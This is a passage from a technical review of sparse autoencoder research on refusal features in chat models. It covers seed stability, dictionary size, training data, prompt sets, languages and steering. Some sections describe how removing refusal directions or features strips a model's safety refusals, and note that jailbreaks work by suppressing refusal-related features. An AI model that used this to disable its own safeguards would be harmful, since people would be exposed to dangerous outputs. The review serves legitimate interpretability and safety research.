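Here *D* and *D′* contain the feature directions of the two SAEs, and Π reorders the features and can flip their signs.

The second condition is necessary because two SAEs can have the same directions and still activate different features. In the earlier example, the directions were (1, 0) for video games, (0, 1) for refusal and (0.6, 0.8) for weapons. An SAE could reconstruct the activation (0.6, 0.8) exactly with the weapons feature at strength 1, or with the video games feature at 0.6 and the refusal feature at 0.8. The refusal feature is active only in the second case. Ranking features by their activations on the selection prompts could therefore pick different refusal features from two SAEs with identical dictionaries.

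Nelson and colleagues added three changes to a top-k SAE, one at a time. They allowed negative activation strengths, penalised overlap between features that tend to be active together, and replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its output in several steps. In the table, similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched directions. Overlap is the number of matched features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

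| SAE | Artificial data: similarity | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia 160M: similarity | Pythia 160M: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard top-k | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With multi-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

All three changes together made the SAE almost perfectly stable on artificial data but slightly less stable than the standard design on a real language model. On Pythia, allowing negative strengths helped most. These SAEs have 40 active features per token, so the overlap of 0.40 means roughly 23 match between runs, and 0.63 means about 31. Redesigning the SAE can reduce the effect of the seed, but researchers who compare datasets still need several runs.

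### Dictionary size

If the frequency argument is right, a larger dictionary should recover missing features, and Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature is consistent with this. But a larger dictionary may not keep all the features of a smaller one.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* tests this with the safety features that Templeton and colleagues listed for Claude 3 Sonnet. Only 7 of the 22 features listed for the 1-million-feature dictionary had a related feature on the list for the 34-million-feature dictionary. These 7 included features for biological weapons, terrorist attacks and plots to take over the world. The 15 without a match included features for phishing, spying, and harm and abuse in general.

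The tally is very rough. It compares written descriptions of features instead of their directions, and some of the matches are loose, such as pairing a feature for things that seem harmless but are dangerous with one for people tricking others. The published lists also cover only a selection of features. One commenter gave 80% odds that a search of the full 34-million-feature dictionary would find at least some of the missing ones.

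Even an exact count would not isolate the effect of size, because SAEs of the same size can learn different features in separate training runs. In the tally, 68% of features are missing, while Paulo and Belrose found that 70% were unshared between two equally large SAEs on Llama 3 8B. The two measures are not directly comparable, but their similarity shows that the tally gives little reason to attribute the missing features to dictionary size.

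Paulo and Belrose varied size more carefully in Pythia 160M and found that wider dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features across seeds. A wider dictionary may contain more concepts in total, but which ones it contains depends more on the random seed.

#### Why wider dictionaries split features

Width can also make a general feature harder to find. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived conditions that features must meet if the dictionary has reached a minimum of the standard loss with an L1 penalty. For two features *i* and *j* that are sometimes both inactive, one of these conditions reduces to

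$$\cos(d_i, d_j) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{M_{ij}}{\bar z_j},$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the mean activation of *j* over all tokens and $M_{ij}$ is the highest activation of *j* on any token where *i* is inactive.

If feature *j* is sometimes strongly active without feature *i*, the right-hand side is below −1 and any pair of directions satisfies the condition. If *j* is never active without *i*, then $M_{ij}$ is zero and the cosine similarity must be 1, so the two features share one direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a general feature and a narrower one that is active only when the general one is.

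Suppose one feature covers harmful requests in general and another covers requests about bombs. Every bomb request is also a harmful request, so the pair is unstable. Training can make the general feature inactive on bomb requests, or replace it with separate features for bombs, poisons, fraud and so on. In both cases, no single feature covers all harmful requests.

A wider dictionary has room for more of these narrow features. Dorrell shows that splitting can in principle continue until every distinct direction in the data has its own feature, although this would take an unrealistically large dictionary. Greater width may therefore capture more rare concepts but make control through a single feature less effective. That would fit Goyal and colleagues' finding that suppressing one toxic feature worked less well in the wider of two Gemma SAEs.

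SAE size alone was also not enough to produce specific features for biological weapons in Claude. One could test this directly for refusal by taking web-text SAEs of increasing width and measuring how closely the best single feature in each matches the refusal direction.

### Amount of training text

Dictionaries also differ in how much text they were trained on, which is easy to confuse with the kind of text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of FineWeb and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They kept the language model, layer, dictionary size and other settings the same. The table gives the share of features that match the 500-million-token SAE under Paulo and Belrose's definition.

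| Gemma 2 2B | 5 million tokens | 25 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU SAE | 28% | 41% | 47% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations almost equally well but share few features just because one was trained on less text.

Ghosh and colleagues probably used the same seed throughout, since two of the three matched pairs they print have the same index in both dictionaries. SAEs that differed in both seed and amount of training text would presumably share even fewer features. There was also no second 500-million-token run, so it is unclear what match rate to expect from two SAEs trained on the same amount of text.

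### Base models and chat models

Base models do not reliably refuse harmful requests, so chat training must change something that an SAE could detect. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that chat training mostly affects when existing features are active and creates few new ones. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using general web text, then tested the SAEs on other text and on the chat versions of the models.

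Switching from web text to chat text raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model as well added another 2–3%. The change of text therefore affected reconstruction more than the change of model did, as was also true for refusal in the Qwen 1.5 experiment.

The Qwen2.5 models showed little loss from either change. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in their base models' training text. If Qwen 1.5 was also trained on a lot of conversation, its base model may represent chats unusually well, and an SAE trained on another family's base model might not learn as good a refusal feature from chat text.

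They also studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They took one SAE trained on the base model and ranked its features by how much more active each was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, first in the base model and then in the chat model. The two top-64 lists shared only 5 features. The SAE and the prompts were the same both times, so chat training had changed which features responded to harm.

To test whether these features affect refusal, Galichin and colleagues combined each set of 64 to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as effectively as removing the refusal direction itself. Removing the one built from the base model's features left about 70% of replies safe. Adding the direction built from the chat model's features made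 the model refuse about half of harmless prompts, compared with under 5% for the one built from the base model's features.

An SAE trained on a base model and web text can therefore contain features that control refusal in the chat model, but researchers need to select them using the chat model's activations. The result also fits the view that web-text SAEs spread refusal over many features, since the top feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to the refusal direction and control required at least 32 features.

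The evidence that chat training reuses old features is less complete. Even the 64 chat-based features left about 74% of the squared length of the refusal direction unexplained, so chat training may also have created directions that the SAE does not represent. Some of the apparent drift may also come from a difference in prompt format. The base model has no chat template, so Galichin and colleagues measured its activations at a line break after the instruction. They had also trained SAEs on the chat models with chat text. Repeating the refusal test with the Gemma 2 2B SAE from that set would have shown whether it needed fewer features.

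### Changing the training text

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) come closest to separating the effects of text and seed. They suspected that SAEs become unstable when trained on text unlike what the language model has learned to handle. To avoid such text, they had each model generate a dataset from an empty prompt. For each model and dataset, they trained two SAEs with different seeds and measured the share of matching features.

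| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text generated by the model | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71% | 22% |
| Open-Instruct instructions | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN instructions | 61% | 13% |

Both Pythia models are base models with no instruction training, so the instruction datasets were unfamiliar to them. In the larger model, SAEs trained on these datasets were less consistent across seeds. Training a base-model SAE on chats may therefore require more seeds than training one on web text.

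Generated text mostly lost its advantage over web text in the five other models. In four of them, SAEs trained on generated text agreed less than those trained on either the Pile or FineWeb. In Llama 3.1 8B, agreement was only about 9–11% for all three datasets. Given what Ghosh and colleagues found, the small amount of training text, 150 million tokens, may partly explain this.

These results show that the choice of text affects how reproducible a dictionary is. They do not show how much dictionaries differ between two kinds of text, because Cho and colleagues matched SAEs only with others trained on the same dataset (they measured $S_{AA}$ and $S_{BB}$ but not $S_{AB}$).

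The choice of activations from the same text can also matter. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that picks activations as different from one another as possible. The diverse selection produced features that were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons, but the autoencoder reconstructed activations less well.

#### Training on a single subject

*Resurrecting the Salmon* tests the argument for specialised training text by training SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 195,000 medical questions and answers and comparing them with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance and had features for subjects such as taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis. The Gemma Scope features the paper lists from medical text were more often for common words such as "often" and "used".

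The medical SAEs were trained on only 49 million tokens, far fewer than Gemma Scope, so more training text cannot explain their advantage. But the training set-ups differed in other ways, and the researchers do not report repeating the runs with other seeds. The whole medical collection has only about 50 million tokens, so little unseen text was left for testing. The result is evidence that training on specialised text helps SAEs reconstruct activations in a narrow field. It is weaker evidence about refusal, which can come up in a conversation on any subject.

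Starting from a general SAE is another option. In 2024, a researcher compared three ways of adapting one for Gemma 2B to school and college subjects, using textbooks of 1 to 10 million tokens:

- fine-tuning the general SAE on the textbooks
- training a small new SAE on the textbooks alone
- training a small "specialised" SAE on whatever the general SAE failed to reconstruct

The first two reconstructed the activations slightly better, but the fine-tuned SAE's features were almost identical to the original ones, so fine-tuning had improved reconstruction without adding features for the subject. The specialised SAE found rarer and newer features. Two raters, who did not know which SAE each feature came from, judged the specialised SAE's features more specific to the subject than those of the SAE trained on textbooks alone.

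The fine-tuning on chats that Smith and colleagues recommend, and that Gemma Scope 2 uses, might help a probe by slightly adjusting many existing features without producing a new feature for refusal. Training a specialised SAE on chats could be a better way to find such a feature. However, the comparison covered only textbooks, and fine-tuning on much more text could have a larger effect.

#### Using a dictionary on unfamiliar text

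Dorrell's conditions give a theoretical reason why the best dictionary depends on the text, because they concern which features are active together, which varies with the kind of text. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in a GPT-2 SAE trained on OpenWebText. No pair broke the condition on OpenWebText or English Wikipedia, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

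In one case, a feature for French loan words was active on French Wikipedia whenever a feature for words such as "as" and "like" was active, although the two had been active separately in English text. The pair is acceptable in an SAE dictionary for English, but an SAE trained to minimum loss on French text would need different features.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a dictionary is good, because a single strong activation of one feature without the other is often enough to pass, and the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. Dorrell also applied an existing dictionary to new text instead of training a second one. The violations therefore show that the old features no longer fit, but not how different new ones would be or whether they would steer the model better. Running the same check on harmful chats would be an easy way to see whether a web-text SAE is suitable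 for studying refusal.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies text, size, seed and model together and then measures refusal. An experiment that did could train SAEs on the base and chat versions of one language model, using either web text or chat text, a small or large dictionary, and five seeds for each combination. This would produce 40 SAEs, all trained on the same number of tokens. For each one, the researchers would measure how closely its best feature matches the refusal direction and how much clamping that feature changes refusals of harmful and harmless prompts. If the text is the main cause, the chat-trained SAEs should do better at both sizes and for nearly every seed.

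A follow-up could vary the share of chat text in the training data. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests a similar test for languages, mixing English and Arabic in different proportions until a feature for detecting Arabic appears. For refusal, the test would show whether adding a small amount of chat text is enough, as the frequency argument implies, or whether mixtures produce features that steer poorly, as McGrath and colleagues suspect.

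Cho and colleagues have published their SAEs, with two seeds for each dataset, so anyone could match the features of a Pile SAE against those of a FineWeb SAE and calculate $S_{AB}$ without new training. Those SAEs do not cover any chat models, so a test of refusal would still require training new SAEs.

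## Do different sets of harmful prompts pick out the same features?

Even with one SAE for one model, the refusal features a researcher selects depend on the prompts used to find them. Requests for hate speech may produce a different list of features from requests for help with crimes. Findings based on one benchmark should carry over to others if the lists mostly overlap, but otherwise a refusal feature may be specific to the benchmark it came from.

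### Eleven sets of prompts

Joad and colleagues ran the most direct test, changing the prompts while keeping the model and dictionary fixed. They drew 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Six sets concern safety: harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, safety-related prompts from CoCoNot, and SORRY-Bench prompts on hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Four more CoCoNot sets contain requests that a model should decline because they treat it as a person, need an ability it lacks, leave out essential information or have no determinate answer. The last set contrasts XSTest's unsafe prompts with its similarly worded safe ones.

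For each set, they computed a dense refusal direction from 32 of its harmful prompts and 32 harmless ones, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The ten sets other than XSTest shared one pool of harmless prompts, so differences between their directions come from the harmful prompts.

The typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 hide wide variation. In Gemma the average over all pairs is 0.55, but the values range from −0.06 to 0.92. This table averages them by group:

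| Average cosine similarity, Gemma 2 9B | Six safety sets | Four other CoCoNot sets | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six safety sets | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Four other CoCoNot sets | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

The direction depends more on the kind of refusal than on the benchmark. The direction from CoCoNot's safety prompts is closer to the four SORRY-Bench directions (average similarity 0.85) than to the other CoCoNot directions. But two sets of harmful prompts can still give noticeably different directions. For example, the directions from WildGuardMix and SORRY-Bench's advice prompts have a similarity of only 0.51.

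Sampling error cannot explain gaps this large. When Joad and colleagues drew new samples of 32 prompts from the same category, the resulting directions had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99. This check is weak for hate speech because the benchmark has only 50 such prompts, so any two samples of 32 must share at least 14. But categories with far more prompts gave similar results.

The sets also differ in subject matter, which could affect the directions. A language model sorted the prompts into 18 subjects, and every set covered many of them. Joad and colleagues then rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering with the new direction made Gemma cite its nature or abilities in 26 of 50 refusals, compared with 6 without steering. Two of the other five rewrites had no such effect,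 and the remaining three changed only 4 to 7 refusals out of 50. The kind of refusal therefore seems to influence the direction, but there is only limited evidence that it has more influence than the subject.

### How shared features can produce different directions

Two sets of harmful prompts can involve the same features and still give different refusal directions. A refusal direction is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, as in the Qwen 1.5 experiment, so the directions can differ when the weights do.

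Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusal in a model depends on two features with perpendicular directions. One responds to harm and the other to tasks the model cannot do. A set of harmful prompts gives them weights of 3 and 1, and a set of impossible requests gives them weights of 1 and 3. The cosine similarity between the two directions is

$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 1 \times 3}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.6,$$

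although they use the same features. If later layers refuse whenever the two strengths add up to enough, both directions push equally hard towards refusal, since each adds a total of 4. The balance between the features could still affect the reason the model gives for refusing.

Joad and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind. They rebuilt each dense direction from the features that ranked highest for its set, and the results had average similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 to the originals. This supports the idea that the directions are sums of refusal features, but it does not show that the sets share those features, because each reconstruction used features chosen for its own set.

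For steering, they took the unweighted average of the ten highest-ranked features' directions. If those directions are perpendicular and equally long, two lists that share *m* features give steering vectors with a cosine similarity of *m*/10, so sharing only half the features would lower the similarity to 0.5.

### How many features the sets share

At each of three layers, Joad and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features of a Gemma Scope SAE by how often they fired on each of 11 prompt sets, and kept the top 1,000 for each set. They report that 878 features at layer 9, 893 at layer 20 and 882 at layer 31 appeared in all 11 lists. Two random lists of 1,000 would share only about 61. Joad and colleagues take the overlap as evidence for a shared core of refusal features, with a tail of more specific ones.

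These totals conflict with the paper's tables of pairwise overlaps. At layer 20, the lists for CoCoNot's safety prompts and XSTest share 767 features. A feature in all 11 lists must be in both of these, so the core can have at most 767 features, not the reported 893. By the same reasoning, the limits are 787 at layer 9 and 731 at layer 31. The overlap is still large, but either the reported size of the core is wrong or the two sets of figures come from different lists.

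The length of the lists is a more serious problem. A feature that is inactive on all 64 prompts has a score of exactly zero, which ranks it above every feature that fires more often on harmless prompts. Suppose only 400 of the 1,000 features in a list had positive scores. The other 600 would have scores of zero, and most of them would never have been active. If the software broke ties by feature number, much the same 600 would appear in every list. Joad and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,000 had positive scores, so some of the core may have nothing to do with refusal.

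The overlaps also bear little relation to how similar the directions are, as these layer 20 figures show:

| Pair of sets, Gemma 2 9B | Cosine similarity of directions | Shared features in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot safety and SORRY-Bench crime | 0.89 | 789 |
| SORRY-Bench hate speech and crime | 0.92 | 951 |
| CoCoNot requests treating the model as a person and XSTest | 0.24 | 936 |
| CoCoNot incomplete requests and XSTest | −0.06 | 849 |

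Different weights on shared features could explain this, as could long lists with many irrelevant features. Comparing the top ten features would be more useful, since those are used for steering, but the paper does not report that comparison.

The closest evidence is Joad and colleagues' list of labelled features, which has seven that recurred across the combined data and individual categories, and 13 that appeared only in particular categories. The 13 include features for anonymous threats and smears, from the hate speech prompts, and for transcribing audio, from CoCoNot's requests beyond the model's abilities. This is consistent with some features being shared across prompt sets and others being specific to certain categories, but it doesn't show how many of one set's top ten features would reappear in another's.

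Even the shared features are hard to interpret, because GPT-4 labelled them differently depending on the prompts it was given. Its label for feature 550 was about communications that harm the public when the prompts came from all the benchmarks, but about unsupported media when they came from CoCoNot. Its label for feature 7137 was about missing attachments for prompts from all the benchmarks, malware and doxxing for SORRY-Bench's crime prompts, and transcribing attached media for CoCoNot's prompts.

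Joad and colleagues suggest that these features respond to different things in different contexts. The features might instead respond to something general, such as a request the model is about to decline. If every available prompt is about crime, a label based on the prompts that activate a feature most strongly will be about crime, whatever the feature represents. Labelling features on a mixture of prompts would reduce this problem, as would including harmless requests and harmful ones that the model answers.

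### Do the features all act as one control?

Joad and colleagues tested whether the directions all raise refusals in the same way. They used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each kind. In their main results for Gemma, the dense directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Most of the directions in Llama and Qwen also brought both refusal rates close to 100%.

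Results this close to the maximum are weak evidence for a single control, because any two vectors strong enough to make a model refuse everything will look the same, even if they work differently. The weaker settings in the paper's appendix are more informative. This table gives the results for Gemma at a strength of 30. The two methods use different scales because averaging ten feature directions produces a shorter vector.

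| Prompts used for selection | Dense direction: harmful refused | Dense direction: harmless refused | Ten features: harmful refused | Ten features: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 97% | 59% | 89% | 70% |
| CoCoNot, safety | 99% | 56% | 84% | 71% |
| SORRY-Bench, hate speech | 98% | 65% | 73% | 56% |
| SORRY-Bench, crime | 98% | 66% | 79% | 59% |
| SORRY-Bench, inappropriate topics | 99% | 60% | 77% | 49% |
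| SORRY-Bench, advice | 98% | 82% | 72% | 57% |
| XSTest | 95% | 65% | 85% | 67% |
| CoCoNot, treats the model as a person | 95% | 38% | 70% | 59% |
| CoCoNot, ability the model lacks | 91% | 38% | 58% | 56% |
| CoCoNot, incomplete | 92% | 38% | 66% | 55% |
| CoCoNot, no determinate answer | 96% | 40% | 77% | 59% |

At this strength, the dense directions make Gemma refuse between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts. They could still all act on a single control, because some may push harder than others. A fair comparison needs directions that make Gemma refuse harmful prompts at the same rate. Five directions bring that rate to 98% or 99%, and they make Gemma refuse 56% to 82% of harmless prompts. But the rate for harmful prompts is so near the maximum that the direction with 82% could still be pushing harder on the same control.

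The refusal rates in the dense results are also unreliable. At a strength of 10, Gemma refused only 20–29% of harmless prompts, although it should have started at 50%, so the test prompts or the scoring must have differed from the paper's description. The comparison between directions is still useful if the paper used the same prompts for all 11.

The feature results are a better test because refusal rates start near 50% and do not reach the maximum. Features selected with SORRY-Bench's inappropriate topics led Gemma to refuse 77% of harmful prompts and 49% of harmless ones. Those selected with CoCoNot's indeterminate requests led it to refuse 77% and 59%. With 100 prompts of each kind, a ten-point difference could easily be chance. Treating the features as one control is therefore a reasonable approximation in Gemma, though they may differ slightly in selectivity.

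The feature lists still differ in how strongly they increase refusal. The same steering setting raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts to 89% with features selected on WildGuardMix, but only to 58% with features selected on requests beyond the model's abilities. An operator who changed the selection prompts would need to readjust the steering strength.

The single-control account fits Llama less well. Features selected with SORRY-Bench's crime prompts made it refuse 60% of harmful prompts but 86% of harmless ones at the weakest steering strength reported. Features selected with the hate speech prompts made it refuse at least 98% of both. Joad and colleagues say they steered Llama 3, but they used an SAE built for Llama 3.1, which might explain some of the odd behaviour.

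The prompt set has a clearer effect on the reasons a model gives for refusing. Joad and colleagues steered each model on 25 harmful prompts per direction and sorted the replies by the reason given. When steered with the direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its nature or abilities in every reply. With the direction derived from incomplete requests, it called the request unclear in 76% of replies. The effect was less consistent elsewhere. In Llama and Qwen, the first of these directions mostly produced refusals on safety grounds.

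The directions were less interchangeable for weakening refusal, as directions from a single prompt set generally transferred poorly to refusals of other kinds.

### How many prompts are needed

Dense directions are stable with 32 prompts per class, but a list of the top ten features may not be, because a small error can move a feature into or out of the list. Small errors tend to cancel out in a dense direction because it averages over everything in the activations.

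For a feature that fires on a share *p* of harmful prompts and *q* of harmless ones, the standard error of its firing-rate score with *n* prompts of each kind is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.1, the score is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.09 for 32 prompts and 0.02 for 500. So with 32 prompts, a feature with a true score of 0.6 could easily rank above one with a true score of 0.7.

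In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this instability on a different task. Reward models tend to prefer answers with headings, lists and bold text, so the researchers looked for features that respond to such formatting. They wrote pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, ranked features by how large and consistent the difference in activation was, and suppressed the top ten. The table shows how the list changed with the number of pairs. The last column gives accuracy on the hardest comparisons in a benchmark, where the wrong answer has the better formatting.

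| Pairs used for selection | Top-ten features shared with the 500-pair list | Accuracy on hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| No features suppressed | – | 47.3% |
| 50 | 30% | 48.1% |
| 100 | 60% | 48.7% |
| 500 | 100% | 56.5% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 54.1% |

Fifty pairs recovered only three of the ten features and barely improved accuracy. Sun and colleagues describe the results from 100 pairs as comparable to those from 500, which is true of average accuracy but not of hard comparisons, where the gain was 1.4 points with 100 pairs and 9.2 with 500.

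Changing the source of the pairs mattered less than using very few of them. When Sun and colleagues took 500 pairs from the benchmark instead of writing their own, seven of the top ten features stayed the same. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose to 60.5%, but they had selected the features on the same benchmark they used for testing.

These figures may not carry over to refusal. Sun and colleagues searched ten layers with about 131,000 features each, so accidental matches were far more likely than among the 16,384 features at one layer in Joad and colleagues' study. But the pairs Sun and colleagues used had identical wording, whereas harmful and harmless prompts differ in many ways. Drawing a second sample of 32 prompts from the same category and comparing the top ten features from each sample would show how stable refusal features are. Joad and colleagues did this for directions but not for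 features. When they repeated the steering of Gemma with directions computed from up to 128 prompts per set, the results changed by at most four percentage points, but they used the strength at which the model refuses nearly everything.

The ranking method can also change which features are selected. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two selection methods produced nearly identical overall patterns of change across prompt edits, with a correlation of 0.986. Their feature lists had an overlap of 0.698 (features in both lists divided by features in either), so lists of equal length would share about 82% of their features.

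*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports a more extreme case, using rows of a model's weights instead of SAE features. The top 1% of rows for hate speech overlapped with those for crime, and the medical rows with the legal ones, but the overlap between the two pairs was at most 0.13. Two selection methods applied to the same model and subject had an overlap of 3–6%, yet editing either set of rows produced high refusal rates. Low overlap between two sets therefore doesn't prove that they control different things, since a model may have several groups of components that can each produce refusal.

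### Features selected in one domain

Features can also fail to transfer when the concept stays the same but the kind of prompt changes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studies answerability, or whether a model has the information to answer a question. Answerability is close to CoCoNot's incomplete and indeterminate requests, although the paper measures detection and does not steer the model.

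They searched Gemma Scope SAEs for a Gemma 2 chat model, using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. The best single features were about 80% accurate on other SQuAD questions. Heindrich and colleagues then tested those features on four other kinds of question:

- similar questions about passages, from a dataset called IDK
- yes-or-no questions about passages, from BoolQ
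- equations that could be solved only if all the variables had values
- questions about the age of a person who was either famous or invented

At layer 31, several SQuAD features worked well on the equations and a few did well on IDK and the questions about people, but they did poorly on BoolQ. When the researchers searched each of the five datasets separately, they always found a feature in the dictionary with over 80% accuracy. At layer 20, however, the good features for BoolQ, equations and people were not the ones found with SQuAD.

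Features selected with BoolQ transferred less well than those selected with SQuAD, even though both datasets use questions about passages. Heindrich and colleagues suggest this is because BoolQ covers only one type of unanswerable question, made by pairing a question with a passage from a similar example. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on the original dataset but did not beat the best single feature on the others. Rewording the instructions around the SQuAD questions made little difference, so the content of the examples seems to matter more than the template.

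Linear probes also transferred unevenly. A probe trained on SQuAD did badly on the questions about people, where a few SAE features did better. Smith and colleagues' linear probe for harmful intent, by contrast, classified unfamiliar prompts almost perfectly. For refusal, the safest approach is to select features on several benchmarks and test them on a benchmark that wasn't used for selection.

### Features selected in one language

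An informal study posted online translated 200 entries from a jailbreak benchmark into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish and ran them through the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to test whether refusal features keep their meaning across languages. For each of about 16,000 SAE features, it tested whether higher activation predicted refusal. Feature 14018 predicted refusal in English but compliance in Japanese. Dozens of other features that predicted refusal in English had a weaker or reversed relationship with refusal in the other languages.

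The sample is too small to support strong conclusions. Feature 14018 had a *p*-value of 0.014 in English, which is unremarkable after a search through thousands of features, because some will look predictive by chance and then fail in any new sample, including another English one. A language model translated the prompts, and no person checked the translations. Another language model judged refusal from the first 30 tokens of each reply, and a commenter pointed out that a Japanese refusal may open with polite phrases that use up those tokens. Repeating the test on a second set of English prompts would help separate the effect of language from chance.

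*Qwen-Scope* provides stronger evidence, though on toxicity rather than refusal. The Qwen team selected toxicity features separately in 13 languages. The top ten features overlapped most between closely related languages, especially European ones. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and somewhat higher in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. This fits with how unevenly features selected in English transferred to other languages.

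Dense refusal directions also vary by language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that these directions are nearly parallel across languages in which models reliably refuse harmful requests. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extends the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. At the layer used for English, the Belarusian direction was close to the English one, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions were almost perpendicular to it.

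Ivanova then added the English direction while the model answered harmful requests in each language:

| Language | Harmful requests answered without steering | With the English direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

The English direction helped in all three languages, but the model still answered over 40% of harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25, whereas Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30. Comparing directions at a single layer can therefore understate how much two languages have in common. The same could apply to SAE features, since each SAE covers only one layer. Ivanova tested only one model and relied on machine translation, which she checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and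 Farsi.

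## Can feature steering refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones?

O'Brien and colleagues describe a "fundamental tension" between steering a model for safety and keeping its general abilities. If that tension is inherent to steering, better features will not remove it. But it may come from which features researchers steer with and whether they steer on every prompt, both of which they can change.

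### The limits of a constant push

A simple model shows why steering on every prompt tends to cause over-refusal. Suppose a language model refuses a prompt *x* whenever an internal refusal signal *r*(*x*) exceeds a threshold τ. Steering that adds the same amount α to every prompt's signal changes the rule to

$$r(x) + \alpha > \tau, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad r(x) > \tau - \alpha.$$

Steering a model toward refusal has the same effect as lowering its threshold for refusing. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the threshold is 5, a disguised harmful request has a signal of 3, and a harmless question about killing a Python process has a signal of 4. Any steering strong enough to make the model refuse the harmful request will also make it refuse the harmless one.

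Another drawback of clamping is that it sets the feature to the same value on every prompt. This changes the feature most on prompts where it was least active, and the clamped feature no longer indicates which prompts are harmful.

In the simple model, all refusal steering acts on one signal. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that this is roughly true, at least in Gemma. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) provides related evidence from inside Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. It compares three dense refusal vectors obtained by different methods, one as a difference of means and two by training on example replies. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42.

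The researchers then searched for each vector's circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that carries most of the steering effect. They estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference between the steered and unsteered outputs, and kept the most important ones. About 10% of the connections reproduced 85% of the effect. About 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit also appeared in larger circuits found with other vectors. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, whereas random circuits twice the size carried less than 10%.

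Steering also had little effect on where the model directed its attention. An attention head's scores determine which tokens it reads, and its values determine what information it passes on. Freezing the scores as they were without steering weakened steering's effect by only 9% on average across three models, while freezing the values the same way weakened it by 64%. The steering vectors therefore seem to work without making the model attend more to the suspicious parts of a prompt.

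Cheng and colleagues did not test SAE features, and they compared vectors at only one layer of each model. But steering with a feature also adds a vector to the residual stream, so it may well act through the same circuit. If so, replacing a dense direction with a feature would not by itself make steering more selective.

More selective steering has to be stronger on some prompts than on others, based on information that the refusal signal lacks. Harm features may provide that information. Yeo and colleagues found that models have separate sets of features for harm and refusal, and that jailbreaks work by suppressing features related to refusal. When the harm features stay active, a system could use them to decide when to steer, and then steer with the refusal features.

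### Reducing over-refusal directly

Another option is to start with a model that refuses too much and steer it to refuse fewer harmless requests. In *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, a 2025 workshop paper, Deng, Nie and colleagues add individual feature directions at chosen layers and measure how each one changes refusals. They group the influential features by whether they are linked to answering harmful requests, answering safe requests, or triggering refusal.

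Steering with a single feature reportedly reduces over-refusal while preserving safety and general ability, and works better than earlier dense methods. This suggests that steering can make a model refuse fewer harmless prompts without also making it refuse fewer harmful ones. However, testing many features and keeping the best one is a form of tuning, so the comparison is fair only if the dense directions went through a similar search.

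An SAE may not be necessary for this, either. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reduces false refusals by removing a single dense vector from the model's activations. A direct comparison would need to give both methods the same prompts and the same number of attempts to find a good vector.

### Suppressing the harmful answer

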